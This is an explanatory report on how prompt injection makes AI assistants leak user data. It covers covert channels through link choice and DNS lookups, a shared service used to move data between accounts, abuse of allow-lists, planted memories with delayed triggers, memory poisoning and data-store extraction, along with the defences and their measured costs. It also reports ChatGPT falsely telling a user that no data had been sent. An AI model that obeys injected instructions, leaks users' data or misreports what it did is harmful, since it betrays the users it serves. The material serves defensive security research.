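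The rule was not strict enough because it controlled who wrote the addresses but not the choice between them, which is how the data left. If a page offers n links, the choice of one can convey up to log₂ n bits, and k such choices in a row can convey up to k × log₂ n bits. With 16 links per page, each choice conveys up to 4 bits and ten choices convey up to 40, which is far too little for a mailbox but plenty for a short fact.

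Anthropic fixed the flaw by no longer letting the tool follow links from the pages it fetches. It paid Paul no reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. In its 2025 instructions for software developers, Anthropic had warned that some risk of exfiltration remained and had listed links from earlier fetches among the permitted addresses. Willison mentions no use of the flaw apart from Paul's demonstration. The fix makes the assistant less useful for research because it can no longer follow links from one page to the next.

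Browsers with built-in assistants are harder to restrict in this way because they have to move from site to site, and may do so while the user is logged in to other accounts. In October 2025 the security team at Brave, which also makes a browser, showed that hostile pages could make two of them, Perplexity's Comet and Fellou, send out private details, which in Fellou's case came from the user's Gmail. Willison could not tell from Brave's post whether either vendor had fixed the problem.

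### Code that could still look up names

Assistants often analyse spreadsheets or draw charts by writing and running a program. The program runs in a container, an isolated environment on the vendor's servers that may hold the user's uploaded files. A program with a normal internet connection could send those files anywhere, so vendors block the connection.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes three safeguards in OpenAI's design that were meant to stop sensitive data from leaving without the user's knowledge. The container could not contact outside servers directly. ChatGPT's web search would not send out sensitive chat content in a specially written query. Customised versions of ChatGPT could send data to outside services, but only after a dialog showed the user the data and its destination and asked for approval.

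OpenAI's container blocked connections to websites but still allowed name lookups as part of its normal operation. Before a computer connects to a website, it uses the Domain Name System (DNS) to look up the numerical address for the site's name. If the first server doesn't have the address, the query passes through other servers until it reaches the one responsible for that domain. Anyone who owns a domain can run that last server and record the queries, so the name being looked up can carry a small amount of data out even if no connection to the site follows.

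To use this route, an attacker had to get instructions into the conversation. In Check Point's main example, a user copies a prompt from a website offering productivity tips. A customised assistant could also contain the instructions from the start. Once they were in place, every new message could leak, and the victim saw no warning or request for approval. According to Check Point, this was because the model operated as if the container had no way to send data out, so it did not treat the lookups as a data transfer.

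Name lookups are a slow way to move large files, but an attacker can use the language model to condense a file and send only the valuable parts. In one demonstration, the user uploaded laboratory results and described some symptoms. The attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment, which were short and more revealing than most of the document. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it had not, so an assistant's assurance is poor evidence that a conversation stayed private.

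The answers to lookups travelled back into the container, so the channel could carry data in as well as out. Check Point used it to send commands and receive their results, which amounts to remote control of the environment where ChatGPT runs code. The commands and results did not appear in the conversation, and the safety checks on ChatGPT's replies did not apply to them.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem. OpenAI finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026, and Check Point published on 30 March. Check Point's account mentions no case of malicious use, though a victim would have had little chance of noticing one. ReLeak's code exit shows that Microsoft's sandbox still let data out that summer. Nothing published suggests that the two environments leaked by the same means. Both vendors had said that code inside could not reach the internet, but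 this was true only of the routes they had thought to block.

### A service shared between accounts

Data can reach an attacker without crossing the public internet. In September 2026, Check Point published a second finding about ChatGPT's containers, in which data moved from one customer's account to another's.

The containers sometimes need extra software. OpenAI supplied it from an internal store that every container could reach, so that they would not need internet access. Containers belonging to different accounts could not contact each other directly, which was meant to keep them apart. But any container could attach notes to items in the store, and any other container could read those notes. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that Check Point confirmed this by writing a note from one account and reading it moments later from another.

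The attacker left a task in the store. The victim had to receive a prompt, or open a shared conversation, that told ChatGPT to look there. During its next ordinary reply, the victim's ChatGPT collected the task, carried it out with the victim's permissions and left the result in the store, where the attacker's session picked it up. In the demonstration, ChatGPT retrieved email data from the victim's connected Gmail account, and an attacker could take more from victims who had connected more apps.

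The victim received a normal answer to their question. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), the only clue was a label beside the answer, which ChatGPT logged after it had read the data. Even a user who understood the label could not have used it to stop the theft.

OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the store out of service. Neither article gives the date or reports that anyone stole user data this way. However, Check Point told medianet that it had demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to a compromise of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and that both cases originated in the same internal service. If that is right, someone else used the service to do harm, though against a different target.

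A monitor that checked only for traffic leaving OpenAI's network would have missed this theft. The data went to a service that the containers were supposed to use, and the attacker read it there as another customer.

### Exits through trusted services

Not every reported flaw has been fixed. In November 2025 the security company PromptArmor showed that Antigravity, Google's programming assistant, could leak a user's credentials and code. Google listed data exfiltration through the assistant as a known issue it was working to fix. In January 2026 Willison reported that PromptArmor had also got files out of Anthropic's Claude Cowork, and in May he reported a leak of files from Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. Neither post mentions a fix. Reports in August 2026 described a flaw in xAI's assistant Grok as unfixed.

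Where vendors did act, they usually closed the particular route that researchers had shown them. Ending one leak through Bing did not end the next, and neither fix could have affected Copilot's saved files. Several of the routes had something else in common, which was that they ran through a service the product already trusted. An allow-list controls only the first destination of a request. If A is the set of permitted services and F(A) is the set of places to which those services will pass on what they receive, data can reach

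A ∪ F(A),

where ∪ means "together with", and further still if the services in F(A) also forward requests. An attacker needs to be able to read only one place in the combined set. Teams and Bing were both in A, and each had a function that would contact any server it was given, so F(A) included the attacker's.

An attacker can also collect data through their own account on a permitted service, without the service having to forward it. Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, where anyone can create a form that stores data sent in a request. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, an injection in one email made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical messages, to an attacker's form. In January 2026, Willison credited Superhuman with treating the report as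 urgent and fixing the flaw.

A list of trusted domains can also become outdated. Agentforce, an assistant from the business software company Salesforce, was still allowed to load images from a domain whose registration had expired. In 2025 researchers at Noma Security registered the domain and sent Salesforce's assistant a sales enquiry containing hidden instructions. When an employee asked the assistant about the enquiry, it sent customer data to the researchers' server. Salesforce corrected the list and added a check that stops the assistant from producing links to untrusted sites.

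Salesforce's second measure is broader than most of the fixes above because it restricts both the assistant's output and what the browser will load. It still depends on someone knowing what every trusted site can do with a request, which can change when the site adds a feature or changes owners. Bing was already on the allow-list that Ravia published in 2025, and Microsoft did not close the ReLeak route through Bing until 15 November 2026.

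## Planted memories and delayed activation

A prompt injection normally stops working when the conversation ends, because the next conversation starts with a new context. It can last much longer if the assistant saves some of the attacker's text in memory that later conversations load, and blocking the routes by which data leaves does not remove that text.

### From one conversation to the next

Suppose the mailbox assistant can now both read and send mail. While looking for news of the deposit, it reads an attacker's email containing a passage designed to be saved in its notes. In some products, the model saves notes itself through a tool call. In others, such as those built on the memory software Mem0, a separate model reads the conversation and extracts facts to store. Either model may record the attacker's text as if it were something the user wanted. The assistant then answers the question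 about the deposit, and the user notices nothing.

Weeks later, the user asks for help with a tax return and mentions their income. The harness may load the planted note because its memory search matches the note to the request, or because it adds every stored memory to the context. If the model follows the note, it emails the user's message to the attacker.

Harnesses often place memories in the system prompt. *Trojan Hippo Bench* points out that models highly trust this part of the context, so a planted note can get past defences that look for hostile instructions in emails and other tool results. Matsuoka also counts startup files, document collections used for retrieval and an assistant's records of past tasks as memory stores, because software reloads them in later sessions.

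### The trigger formula

A planted note may act in every later conversation or wait for a particular topic or event. Matsuoka covers both cases with one formula, in which the system follows one of two policies:

p_θ(a | x, e, m, h) = p_mal(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 1

p_θ(a | x, e, m, h) = p_benign(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 0

The left side is the probability that the system produces the reply or action a. It depends on the model's weights θ, the current input x, the environment e (such as retrieved documents and tool descriptions), the memory m and the harness h, including its permissions. The trigger predicate T equals 1 when the conditions for the harmful policy hold and 0 otherwise. In the tax example, T equals 1 when m contains the planted note, x concerns tax and h lets the assistant send mail. Here the weights are the ones the developer released, but the formula also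 describes a backdoored model, in which θ contains the rule.

Someone who tests the model in a plain chat window can vary only x. The memory is empty and there is no mail tool, so in this example T stays at 0 whatever the tester types. The model passes, and it should, because nothing is wrong with its weights. But the test doesn't show what the same model would do with this user's memory and mail account attached.

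Testing the complete system is better but cannot cover every possible trigger. Matsuoka's list of triggers includes dates, the presence of a certain tool, events spread over several turns and combinations of ordinary topics. A tester could try each of 1,000 topics, but those topics form about 166 million combinations of three.

Because m and x reach the system separately, they can also come from different people. In the tax example, the attacker writes the note and the victim supplies the trigger. An attacker can also send one message to store a rule and another months later to activate it. Each message looks less suspicious than one that does both. Blocking the sender of the second message leaves the rule in place, so anyone else who discovers the trigger can still use it.

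### Persistent leaks from ChatGPT

In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a planted-memory attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, which he described in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* on his blog, Embrace The Red. When the user opened an untrusted document or website, hidden instructions in it made ChatGPT save a memory. From then on, ChatGPT sent the attacker all the user's messages and its own replies, in that conversation and every later one.

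The attack sent the data out in the web address of an invisible image. OpenAI had added a check against such images in December 2023, but only to the web version of ChatGPT. The check ran in the user's own software, and the later Mac app lacked it. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that websites could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report, classing it as a model safety issue rather than a security one. Rehberger sent a demonstration of the full data theft in June, and OpenAI fixed the app in September.

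The fix blocked the route used to send data out, but a website could still write to ChatGPT's memory. An attacker who found another route could therefore plant a new note that used it. Radware's *ZombieAgent* later reported a similar result, in which a shared file caused ChatGPT to leak data before answering each new question.

### An ordinary user who poisons a shared memory

Rehberger's attacker was an outsider, but in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked whether an ordinary user could poison a memory shared by everyone on a system. The assistants they studied keep records of past tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples to follow. The attacker types questions that lead the assistant to store misleading records, which it later retrieves when answering another user's question.

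In one experiment, the attacker tried to make an assistant that looks up medical records answer questions about one patient with another patient's data. The researchers also tried to swap medications, products in an online shop and answers to multiple-choice questions. On average, 98.2% of the attempts stored the intended memory record, and 76.8% of the victims' later questions produced the intended error. The second figure ranged from 57.0% for swapped patients to 98.9% for swapped products with GPT-4o.

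Normal use sometimes made the planted memories less effective. In a smaller test of the patient swap, success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of harmless questions rose from 25 to 100, but it stayed above 80% in two other settings. Dong and colleagues also had GPT-4o screen the incoming questions. With a warning written for the medical attack, GPT-4o caught 131 of 135 malicious questions about patients but none of the 135 about shopping. With a general warning, it caught 123 of those about patients but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions.

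This attack corrupts answers but does not give the attacker anyone's data. It also requires users to share a memory, so giving each user a separate store would stop it unless the attacker broke into the victim's account. The attack is still relevant to data theft because the bad records got in easily and, having been written by the assistant itself, were hard to recognise.

### Trojan Hippo

*Trojan Hippo*, a May 2026 paper by Debeshee Das and colleagues, measures the attack in the tax example. Their simulated assistant reads one hostile email, goes through up to 100 harmless sessions, and then receives a message about finance, health, legal matters, tax or identity. The attack succeeds if the assistant emails all the personal details in that message to the attacker. An automated search refined the hostile emails against each combination of topic, memory design and defence, and the researchers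 then tested the best ones on new cases. Each figure below comes from 60 runs with no defence, after 100 harmless sessions.

| Memory design | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, with attacks made for GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent history kept in the context | 100% | 60% | 35% |
| Searchable store of past conversations | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Facts extracted by Mem0 | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| List of memories that the model edits | 85% | 15% | 5% |

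The long wait did not reliably weaken the attack. Results varied widely with the order of the harmless sessions, so small differences in the table are unreliable. The low figures for GPT-5 do not prove that it is safe, because Das and colleagues did not tune any attack to it. The attacker in these tests knew the system prompt, the memory design and the tools, and the assistant could send mail without asking, so an outsider attacking a commercial product might do worse. Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) tested five memory systems in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark published in November, and also found all of them susceptible, though the effects differed greatly between systems.

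Das and colleagues then tried four defences. The results below are for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the searchable store. "Tasks completed" is an average over seven kinds of ordinary work.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | |
| Store only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% | Recalling the assistant's earlier suggestions |
| Save nothing in a session that has read outside content | 5% | 71% | Remembering anything from a session that used the inbox |
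| Limit each stored entry to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Spread thinly over many tasks |
| Block sending once outside content is present | 0% | 71% | Reading mail and replying in one session |

The last defence comes with a proof that a session cannot send mail after loading a note planted by email. The harness marks a session as tainted when the assistant reads the inbox, and marks everything that session saves as tainted too. Loading a tainted memory taints the later session, and a tainted session cannot send mail. The proof assumes that the marks follow the text everywhere, and it does not cover data hidden in the details of other tool calls.

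A defence can damage one kind of work much more than the averages show. Storing only the user's messages cut the assistant's recall of its own suggestions from 95% to 25%. That would matter to someone following a plan the assistant had drawn up, though it might not to someone who uses the assistant to sort mail.

### Topics as triggers

A planted note does not need to name a trigger, because a memory search can supply one. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured separately whether an assistant saved a false memory from a document, whether a later conversation loaded it, and whether the model then acted on it. The chance of the whole attack is the product

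P(saved) × P(loaded, if saved) × P(used, if loaded).

For memories meant to change an assistant's actions, the save rate varied most. When the models controlled their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% of these memories and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%. The rates of loading and acting on a memory depended on whether the later task was related to it. For related tasks, the software loaded the memory in 94% to 98% of cases, and the models acted on it in 60% to 89% of the cases where it was in the context. For unrelated tasks, these ranges were 13% to 18% and 6% to 17%. With a separate memory manager, the complete attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model.

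Most of the planted memories were not meant to steal data, and those that were tended to be harder to plant. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and each assistant saved 24 of the false memories. They chose attacks that had already worked in their experiments, so the result confirms that the weakness exists in real products but does not show how common it is.

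### CoSnitch

In August 2026 the problem appeared in Microsoft's Copilot for personal accounts. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three flaws. The first let a link run an attacker's prompt as soon as the victim opened it, and the second let Copilot send out data from connected apps, such as Gmail, in a web request. The third let hidden text on a web page write an attacker's instructions into Copilot's permanent memory of the user. This could happen when the user asked Copilot to summarise the page, and Copilot would still return a normal summary.

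The planted memory survived the usual responses to a stolen account, such as changing the password, ending all sessions and re-enrolling the user's device. It never expired, and the only record of it was in Copilot's memory settings, which few people open.

Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed them on 18 August 2026. Varonis has seen no sign that anyone exploited them. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* gives the identifier CVE-2026-24301 and a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. TechRadar could not find out how the fix works, so it is unclear whether Microsoft blocked the memory writes or only the ways of using them.

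The data theft that Varonis describes in detail used the link. In its memory example, the planted memory made Copilot present a known software flaw to the user as harmless. Varonis says that a planted memory could also make Copilot forward its replies, but does not describe a test of this. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* reports that Rehberger did combine persistence with data theft in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft has since patched the flaws he used, under CVE-2026-24299.

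### Recording where a memory came from

Warning models to distrust outside text helps some but not others. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to optimize such a warning for the system prompt. The warning reduced the share of false memories that Kimi K2.6 saved to 6.2%, but an attack tailored to it raised the share to 64.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved no false memories in either case.

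Checking a memory's content is also unreliable, since a false statement about a user can look ordinary. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a content filter rejected none of 360 planted memories. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) shows that if the software judges an entry by its content, an attacker can get it trusted just by sounding confident. The paper recommends giving each memory the lower of two scores, one for its source and one for its content, so that good wording cannot raise an email's score above the one given to emails as a source.

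The harness can record the source of each memory when it saves it. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of doing this. Six current models each worked through simulated office jobs spread over 60 sessions, with 150 planted items per model. In one version, the model could see whether each memory came from the user or from an outside document. In another, the harness also prevented outside memories from starting actions and required the user's approval before the model used a value from one, such as a supplier's bank account. The last two columns cover runs without an attacker.

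| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, labels shown | Attack success, labels enforced | Requests completed without asking, no defence | Requests completed without asking, labels shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% |
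| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% |

Labels alone were enough for four of the models. The other two often acted on an outside memory when they had nothing better to use, and Llama did so in 347 of 349 cases. An operator who relies on labels therefore depends on how the model responds to them, and an update can change that.

With enforcement, every model completed 86% of the 105 requests without involving the user. The other 15 requests each required one question or approval, because the assistant needed a genuine fact from an outside document for the first time. The harness then treated that fact as the user's own statement, so the number of interruptions grows with the number of outside facts, not the number of requests.

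Showing labels without enforcing them was worse for the cautious models. The software periodically merged notes on the same subject and gave the merged note the lower of their trust levels. This made the user's own answers untrusted, so the models asked for them again.

These results come from simple planted texts that did not adapt to the defence. The simulated user also always knew the right answer, but a real user might look up the bank account in the attacker's email and confirm the wrong account.

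Using the source only to rank memories can fail badly. In one test of 120 questions in *Utility Under Attack*, the ranking pushed out every memory the assistant needed, and accuracy fell to about 4%. Motwani says this kind of failure happens when the necessary facts come from untrusted sources. Many of the facts in a mailbox come from such sources.

Defences also run when nobody is attacking. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four of them on harmless conversations and found no measurable loss of accuracy, though together they added 4.5% to the amount of text the models processed. One defence, which reviewed memories as the assistant retrieved them, withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions, and an audit of 50 withheld memories found that only two had been withheld for good reason. The check on sources added no overhead, but only because the test treated every message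 as the user's own, so the check never had to act.

### Approval, review and expiry

Asking for approval works only if the user reads the request. In Motwani's tests, every attack failed when the user never approved a planted value. When the user approved half of the planted values, attacks on Llama succeeded 15.3% of the time. The three models that never tried to use an outside memory for an action produced no approval requests, so a careless user could do no harm.

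Motwani's harness prompts the user when the assistant is about to use a value. A product could instead prompt the user before saving one. This would keep a planted note out altogether, but the user would have to judge many entries that never matter, and an entry's later effect is hard to foresee when it is saved.

Rehberger advises ChatGPT users to review their saved memories regularly and delete any that seem wrong. This helps when the product shows a readable list, but Das and colleagues note that users may have nothing to inspect in systems that store searchable pieces of past conversations.

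Expiry limits how long a planted note can stay dormant. Motwani's harness deleted unconfirmed memories from outside sources after 20 sessions, which would have stopped a note that needed to stay dormant for 100. It also deleted genuine facts. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Llama, which had never lacked a necessary detail without the defence, lacked one in 1% to 4% of requests with it. Expiry does little against an attacker who can act shortly before the victim does, as Dong and colleagues point out about shared memories.

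### Cleaning up

After an attack, the operator has to find everything that the hostile text influenced. Deleting the original email leaves the assistant's notes about it in place, because they are separate entries. Motwani tested this by withdrawing every document that had carried a planted item. Between 67% and 93% of the saved items remained without source records, depending on the model, while none remained with them.

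Motwani did not count how many genuine memories were also lost. The harness labelled whole sessions, so a useful fact from the same session as a hostile email would have been lost too. According to Motwani's summary, *MemSecBench* (2026), which follows planted memories from the first write to the repair, found that repairs often delete harmless memories. Matsuoka recommends rebuilding the store from entries whose source is known. The operator should first quarantine the original email or document, since an assistant that reads it again could save the same note.

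## Asking a shared assistant for other people's data

When several people use the same assistant, a dishonest user may be able to ask for someone else's data and read it in the reply, without planting a memory or finding a hidden way to send the data out.

Suppose a letting agency runs an assistant that uses the agency's files to answer questions from tenants and staff about leases, repairs and deposits. Every tenant has a legitimate login, so a tenant who wants a neighbour's bank details can ask the assistant for them.

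### How one assistant reaches several people's data

The agency might keep all its tenancy files in one document store. When someone asks about deposits, the software will retrieve passages about any tenant's deposit unless it checks who is asking. Once the neighbour's file is in the context, only the model refusing to reveal it or an output filter can keep it out of the reply.

A memory shared between users creates a similar risk. Dong and colleagues showed that a user can poison a shared memory of past tasks, and a user may also be able to read other people's data from one. If an employee once had the assistant draft a letter about a tenant's debts, the assistant may retrieve that record when another person makes a similar request.

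The third arrangement involves permissions. The agency might connect the assistant to its tenancy database through a single account that can read every record. When a tenant asks about a neighbour, the database receives a request from the assistant's account, which has permission, and returns the record. Computer security specialists call this the confused deputy problem: a program uses its own broad permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. If A is the set of records the assistant can read and U is the set this user is entitled to read, the records at risk are

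A \ U,

meaning everything in A that is not in U. Telling the model to be discreet leaves this set as large as before, whereas a permission check before retrieval can empty it.

*Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) examines attacks on documents, databases and search indexes that an assistant reaches through tools. These attacks are less predictable than attacks on an ordinary document store because the model chooses a tool and writes the search itself instead of passing on the attacker's words. It may choose a different tool or search for something other than what the attacker wanted.

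### Copying out a document store

*Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a data store someone could copy just by sending queries. Each query named a topic, to influence which text the software retrieved, and asked the model to repeat that text.

The researchers first built their own systems from ten freely available models and a store of recent Wikipedia articles. The articles were newer than the models' likely training data, so the models were probably not repeating memorised text. The largest models tended to copy the retrieved text most faithfully. On a 100-point measure of overlap with that text, Llama 2 scored 80 with 7 billion parameters and 90 with 70 billion. Training models to follow instructions raised the score by an average of 66 points, so training that makes a model useful as an assistant also makes it easier to exploit.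 In a later test with Llama 3, adding an instruction not to repeat the context to the system prompt reduced the share of text recovered only from 88.9% to 87.6%.

In March 2024 the researchers tested GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that people can publish. The simple attack failed, but a version tailored to the product worked on all 25 GPTs they selected, from fields including law, finance and medicine.

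| Target | Queries | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 published GPTs | 1 or 2 each | Text from all 25, about 750 words per query |
| First book in a Harry Potter GPT, 77,000 words | 100 | 41.7% |
| GPT built by the researchers from Wikipedia, 1,569,000 words | 100 | 3.2% |

The last two percentages make the Wikipedia store look much safer than it was. They correspond to roughly 32,000 words of the book and 50,000 words of Wikipedia, so the attack actually copied more text from the larger store. If each of n queries returns w words from a store of W words, the share recovered is at most

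nw / W.

At 750 words per query, 100 queries could return at most 97% of the book or 4.8% of the Wikipedia text. The actual shares were lower, partly because different queries often retrieved the same passages. Even at the full 750 words per query, copying the whole Wikipedia store would take at least 2,100 queries. An operator could notice or limit that many, but a tenant who wants one neighbour's bank details might need only one query.

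*ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that reduces this repetition. The attack uses the replies to estimate which topics a store covers, and directs later queries towards underexplored ones. The paper tests it on stores of medical conversations, emails and synthetic financial records. With 250 queries to a medical assistant based on Llama 2, the attack obtained 574 distinct passages, compared with 445 for the best earlier method. Another method obtained 1,039 passages, but only 277 were distinct. On the email store, 86.4% of queries to the Llama 2 assistant leaked at least one personal detail, such as a phone number.

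These kinds of data were private, but the researchers had built the systems that held them. The published GPTs were a real product, but their stores held files that the builders had uploaded, not records of users. Qi and colleagues thought immediate malicious use was unlikely because many document stores at the time held public material.

### Reading a pooled memory

In 2025, Wang and colleagues studied agent memory with an attack called MEXTRA, in which the attacker can only type queries to the agent. According to *Isolated but Exposed*, MEXTRA uses GPT-4 to write short phrases on varied topics and combines each with a request to disclose whatever the memory search finds. It can prepare all the phrases in advance because it does not adapt them to the agent's replies. The drawback is that later queries increasingly return records the attacker already has.

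Lyu, He and colleagues (2026) presented an adaptive attack on memory in *ADAM*, which appeared in April 2026, a month before *ALDEN*. The attack estimates what kinds of data the memory holds and uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to choose its next query. The researchers reported success rates of up to 100% in tests on three agents, including EHRAgent, which works with electronic health records.

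Despite that figure, the attacker may have obtained only part of the memory, because a successful attempt may reveal very little. *ALDEN*, by the same researchers, for example, counts a query as successful if it leaks any personal identifier, so an attack could score 100% without revealing most of the stored data.

### What separate accounts prevent

Neither document-store study required the attacker to get past a check on who was asking. In *ALDEN*, the reply r to a question q is

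r = G(R(q, K), q),

where K is the whole store, R is the retriever and G is the model. The user's identity does not appear anywhere in the formula, so everybody's questions search the same data. The GPTs worked in much the same way, since anyone who could use one could query its files. These experiments show that models often disclose what is in their context. They do not show that a clever question can defeat permissions enforced by the software.

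If the software first restricts the search to K_u, the records that user u may see, the formula becomes

r = G(R(q, K_u), q).

The attacker can still make the model repeat everything it retrieves, but it will retrieve only passages the attacker was already entitled to read. The letting agency would protect its tenants from each other if it applied this rule to its files, memory and database.

Consumer assistants generally apply such a rule to memory. *Isolated but Exposed* reviewed ChatGPT, Claude and Mem0, found that all three tie each memory to a user, and concluded that extraction by another user is "impossible by construction". MEXTRA relies on shared storage, so it would not work against these products as they are designed. *ADAM* would face the same obstacle with any agent that keeps its users' records separate.

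This guarantee holds only if the separation works. Mem0 stores all users' memories in the same database and separates them by the user identifier attached to each search, so a programming error could in principle return the wrong person's records. In the ChatGPT leak described earlier, data passed between accounts through another service that they shared. Separation by account also doesn't protect people who share a login from each other.

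An attacker can also get around the separation between users through a connected tool. Assistants often include remembered facts in their requests to tools, such as a health condition when booking a medical appointment. *Isolated but Exposed* tested SPORE, an attack by a dishonest tool developer. The tool's replies contain instructions that make the victim's own assistant retrieve more memories and send them to the tool. Separating users' memories doesn't prevent this, because the assistant never opens another user's memory.

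Each test memory held 200 records. With GPT-5-mini and no limit on how often users used the tool, SPORE extracted 80% of the medical records, while MEXTRA, adapted to work from the same position, extracted 3%. When users used the tool only 20 times, SPORE still extracted 47%. On two commercial platforms, Dify and Coze, it extracted between 29.5% and 67.5% of test data, depending on the platform and the pattern of use. The researchers recommend limiting which memories each tool can receive, because warnings in the system prompt still left 32.5% of the records exposed when tool use was unlimited.

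### Inferring a profile from an assistant's choices

All of these attacks try to obtain stored text. In September 2026, Li, Xiao and colleagues asked in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* what an attacker can learn when the assistant never reveals that text. Their attacker is someone the assistant deals with on its user's behalf, such as a collaborator or service provider. This person has no access to the user's account and may send only ordinary requests, not questions about the user's memory or profile.

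Suppose the attacker asks the assistant to suggest restaurants for a meeting, without mentioning diet, and it recommends vegetarian places. Its user may be vegetarian, or the choice may be a coincidence. The attacker repeats the request, then asks for help with catering, again without mentioning diet. The user is more likely to be vegetarian if the assistant keeps choosing vegetarian food, but the attacker abandons that guess if it orders a meat-heavy meal. The assistant never states the user's diet, and each reply looks harmless by itself.

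Li and colleagues automated this process as UMPeek and tested it on four benchmarks and three memory systems, with up to 16 follow-up requests. They scored the results with

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the attacker's claims about the user that are correct and R is the share of the relevant facts that the attacker finds. UMPeek scored 0.619 overall. The best of seven other attacks scored 0.100, and *ADAM* scored 0.002 because the records it was designed to extract were out of reach. That result is compatible with *ADAM*'s high success rates elsewhere, since the two tests measured different things under different access rules.

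Most of the information came from comparing replies. On a smaller balanced sample, the text of the first reply alone scored 0.003, and the full method scored 0.651. A fixed list of about the same number of follow-ups scored 0.281, so basing each request on the previous answers raised the score.

The researchers also tested commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, using invented user histories. For each service, they chose 20 facts they had confirmed it still held, and allowed three requests for each. UMPeek found half of these facts, and about half of its claims were correct. Its average score was 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the best alternative, although the difference on Google's service was within the margin of error. In a separate test of OpenClaw, a personal assistant, the first reply reflected the retained preference in all 25 selected cases. Because the researchers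 tested only facts they knew the systems had kept, these results are weak evidence of how much of a whole profile an attacker could recover.

Summarising memories does not solve this problem. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) reports that summarising an agent's memory substantially reduces extraction with little loss of personalisation. Li and colleagues cite a test in which summaries cut exact recovery of planted strings by 64% to 76%. But a summary that records the user's diet will still affect the choice of restaurant, and UMPeek looks for that effect.

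Defences that checked each reply separately had limited success. Against one of them, UMPeek still recovered about 65% as much after 16 follow-ups as it had with no defence, and against another it recovered about 90% as much. A third defence compared each choice with the one the assistant would have made without knowing the user, and withheld choices that gave too much away. It lowered the average score to 0.187, but no setting stopped the leak completely while keeping the assistant as useful as before. An assistant that ignored its user's diet when choosing restaurants, for example, would reveal nothing about that diet but would be less helpful.

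These methods pose a narrower risk to consumer assistants that keep accounts properly separate. An attacker cannot use them on another customer just by talking to their own copy of the assistant, because that copy draws on the memory saved for the attacker's account. The attacker has to interact with the victim's assistant, so the risk mainly concerns assistants that write to other people or negotiate for their users. The methods are also better at revealing general facts, such as tastes and habits, than exact ones, such as bank details, which seldom affect a choice.

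### Cases in live products

A search of news coverage found no confirmed case in which someone obtained another user's private data from a live assistant just by asking for it. Such cases may have occurred unnoticed, because the victim takes no part in the conversation and the operator's records would show an ordinary question and answer. The closest evidence from a live product comes from the 25 GPTs, where researchers extracted files that the builders had uploaded.

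Other people's conversations can also be exposed without anyone asking an assistant for them. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that an exposed storage area belonging to the AI service 302.ai held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. The news outlet Cybernews discovered the exposure, and no malicious access was confirmed. Permission checks inside an assistant would not have protected those logs, because anyone who found the storage area could bypass the assistant.

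## Assistants built to draw information from their users

A tenant with a question about a deposit might use a free "deposit adviser" that a stranger has published online instead of asking the letting agency. The adviser asks for the tenant's name, address, employer and income, and the tenant types them in. Its builder wanted those details and wrote a system prompt telling it to ask for them, so nobody had to hijack it.

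### What a builder controls

The best-studied examples are GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work. A builder describes the assistant's behaviour in ordinary language, adds any files it should draw on, and switches on tools such as web browsing. The builder can also connect it to outside services through OpenAI's Actions feature. Each Action includes a description of the data the service accepts, and the harness puts this description in the model's context. When the model uses the service, it fills in that data from the conversation.

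The user sees the assistant's name, description and replies, but not its system prompt. So a tenant who asks an assistant for advice can't tell whether it asks about income because the answer affects the advice or because the builder is collecting income data.

A GPT's builder normally needs an Action to send users' answers outside OpenAI's systems. A builder can avoid this by running a separate website that passes users' messages to a model. Every message then goes through the builder's server, and no app store controls the site.

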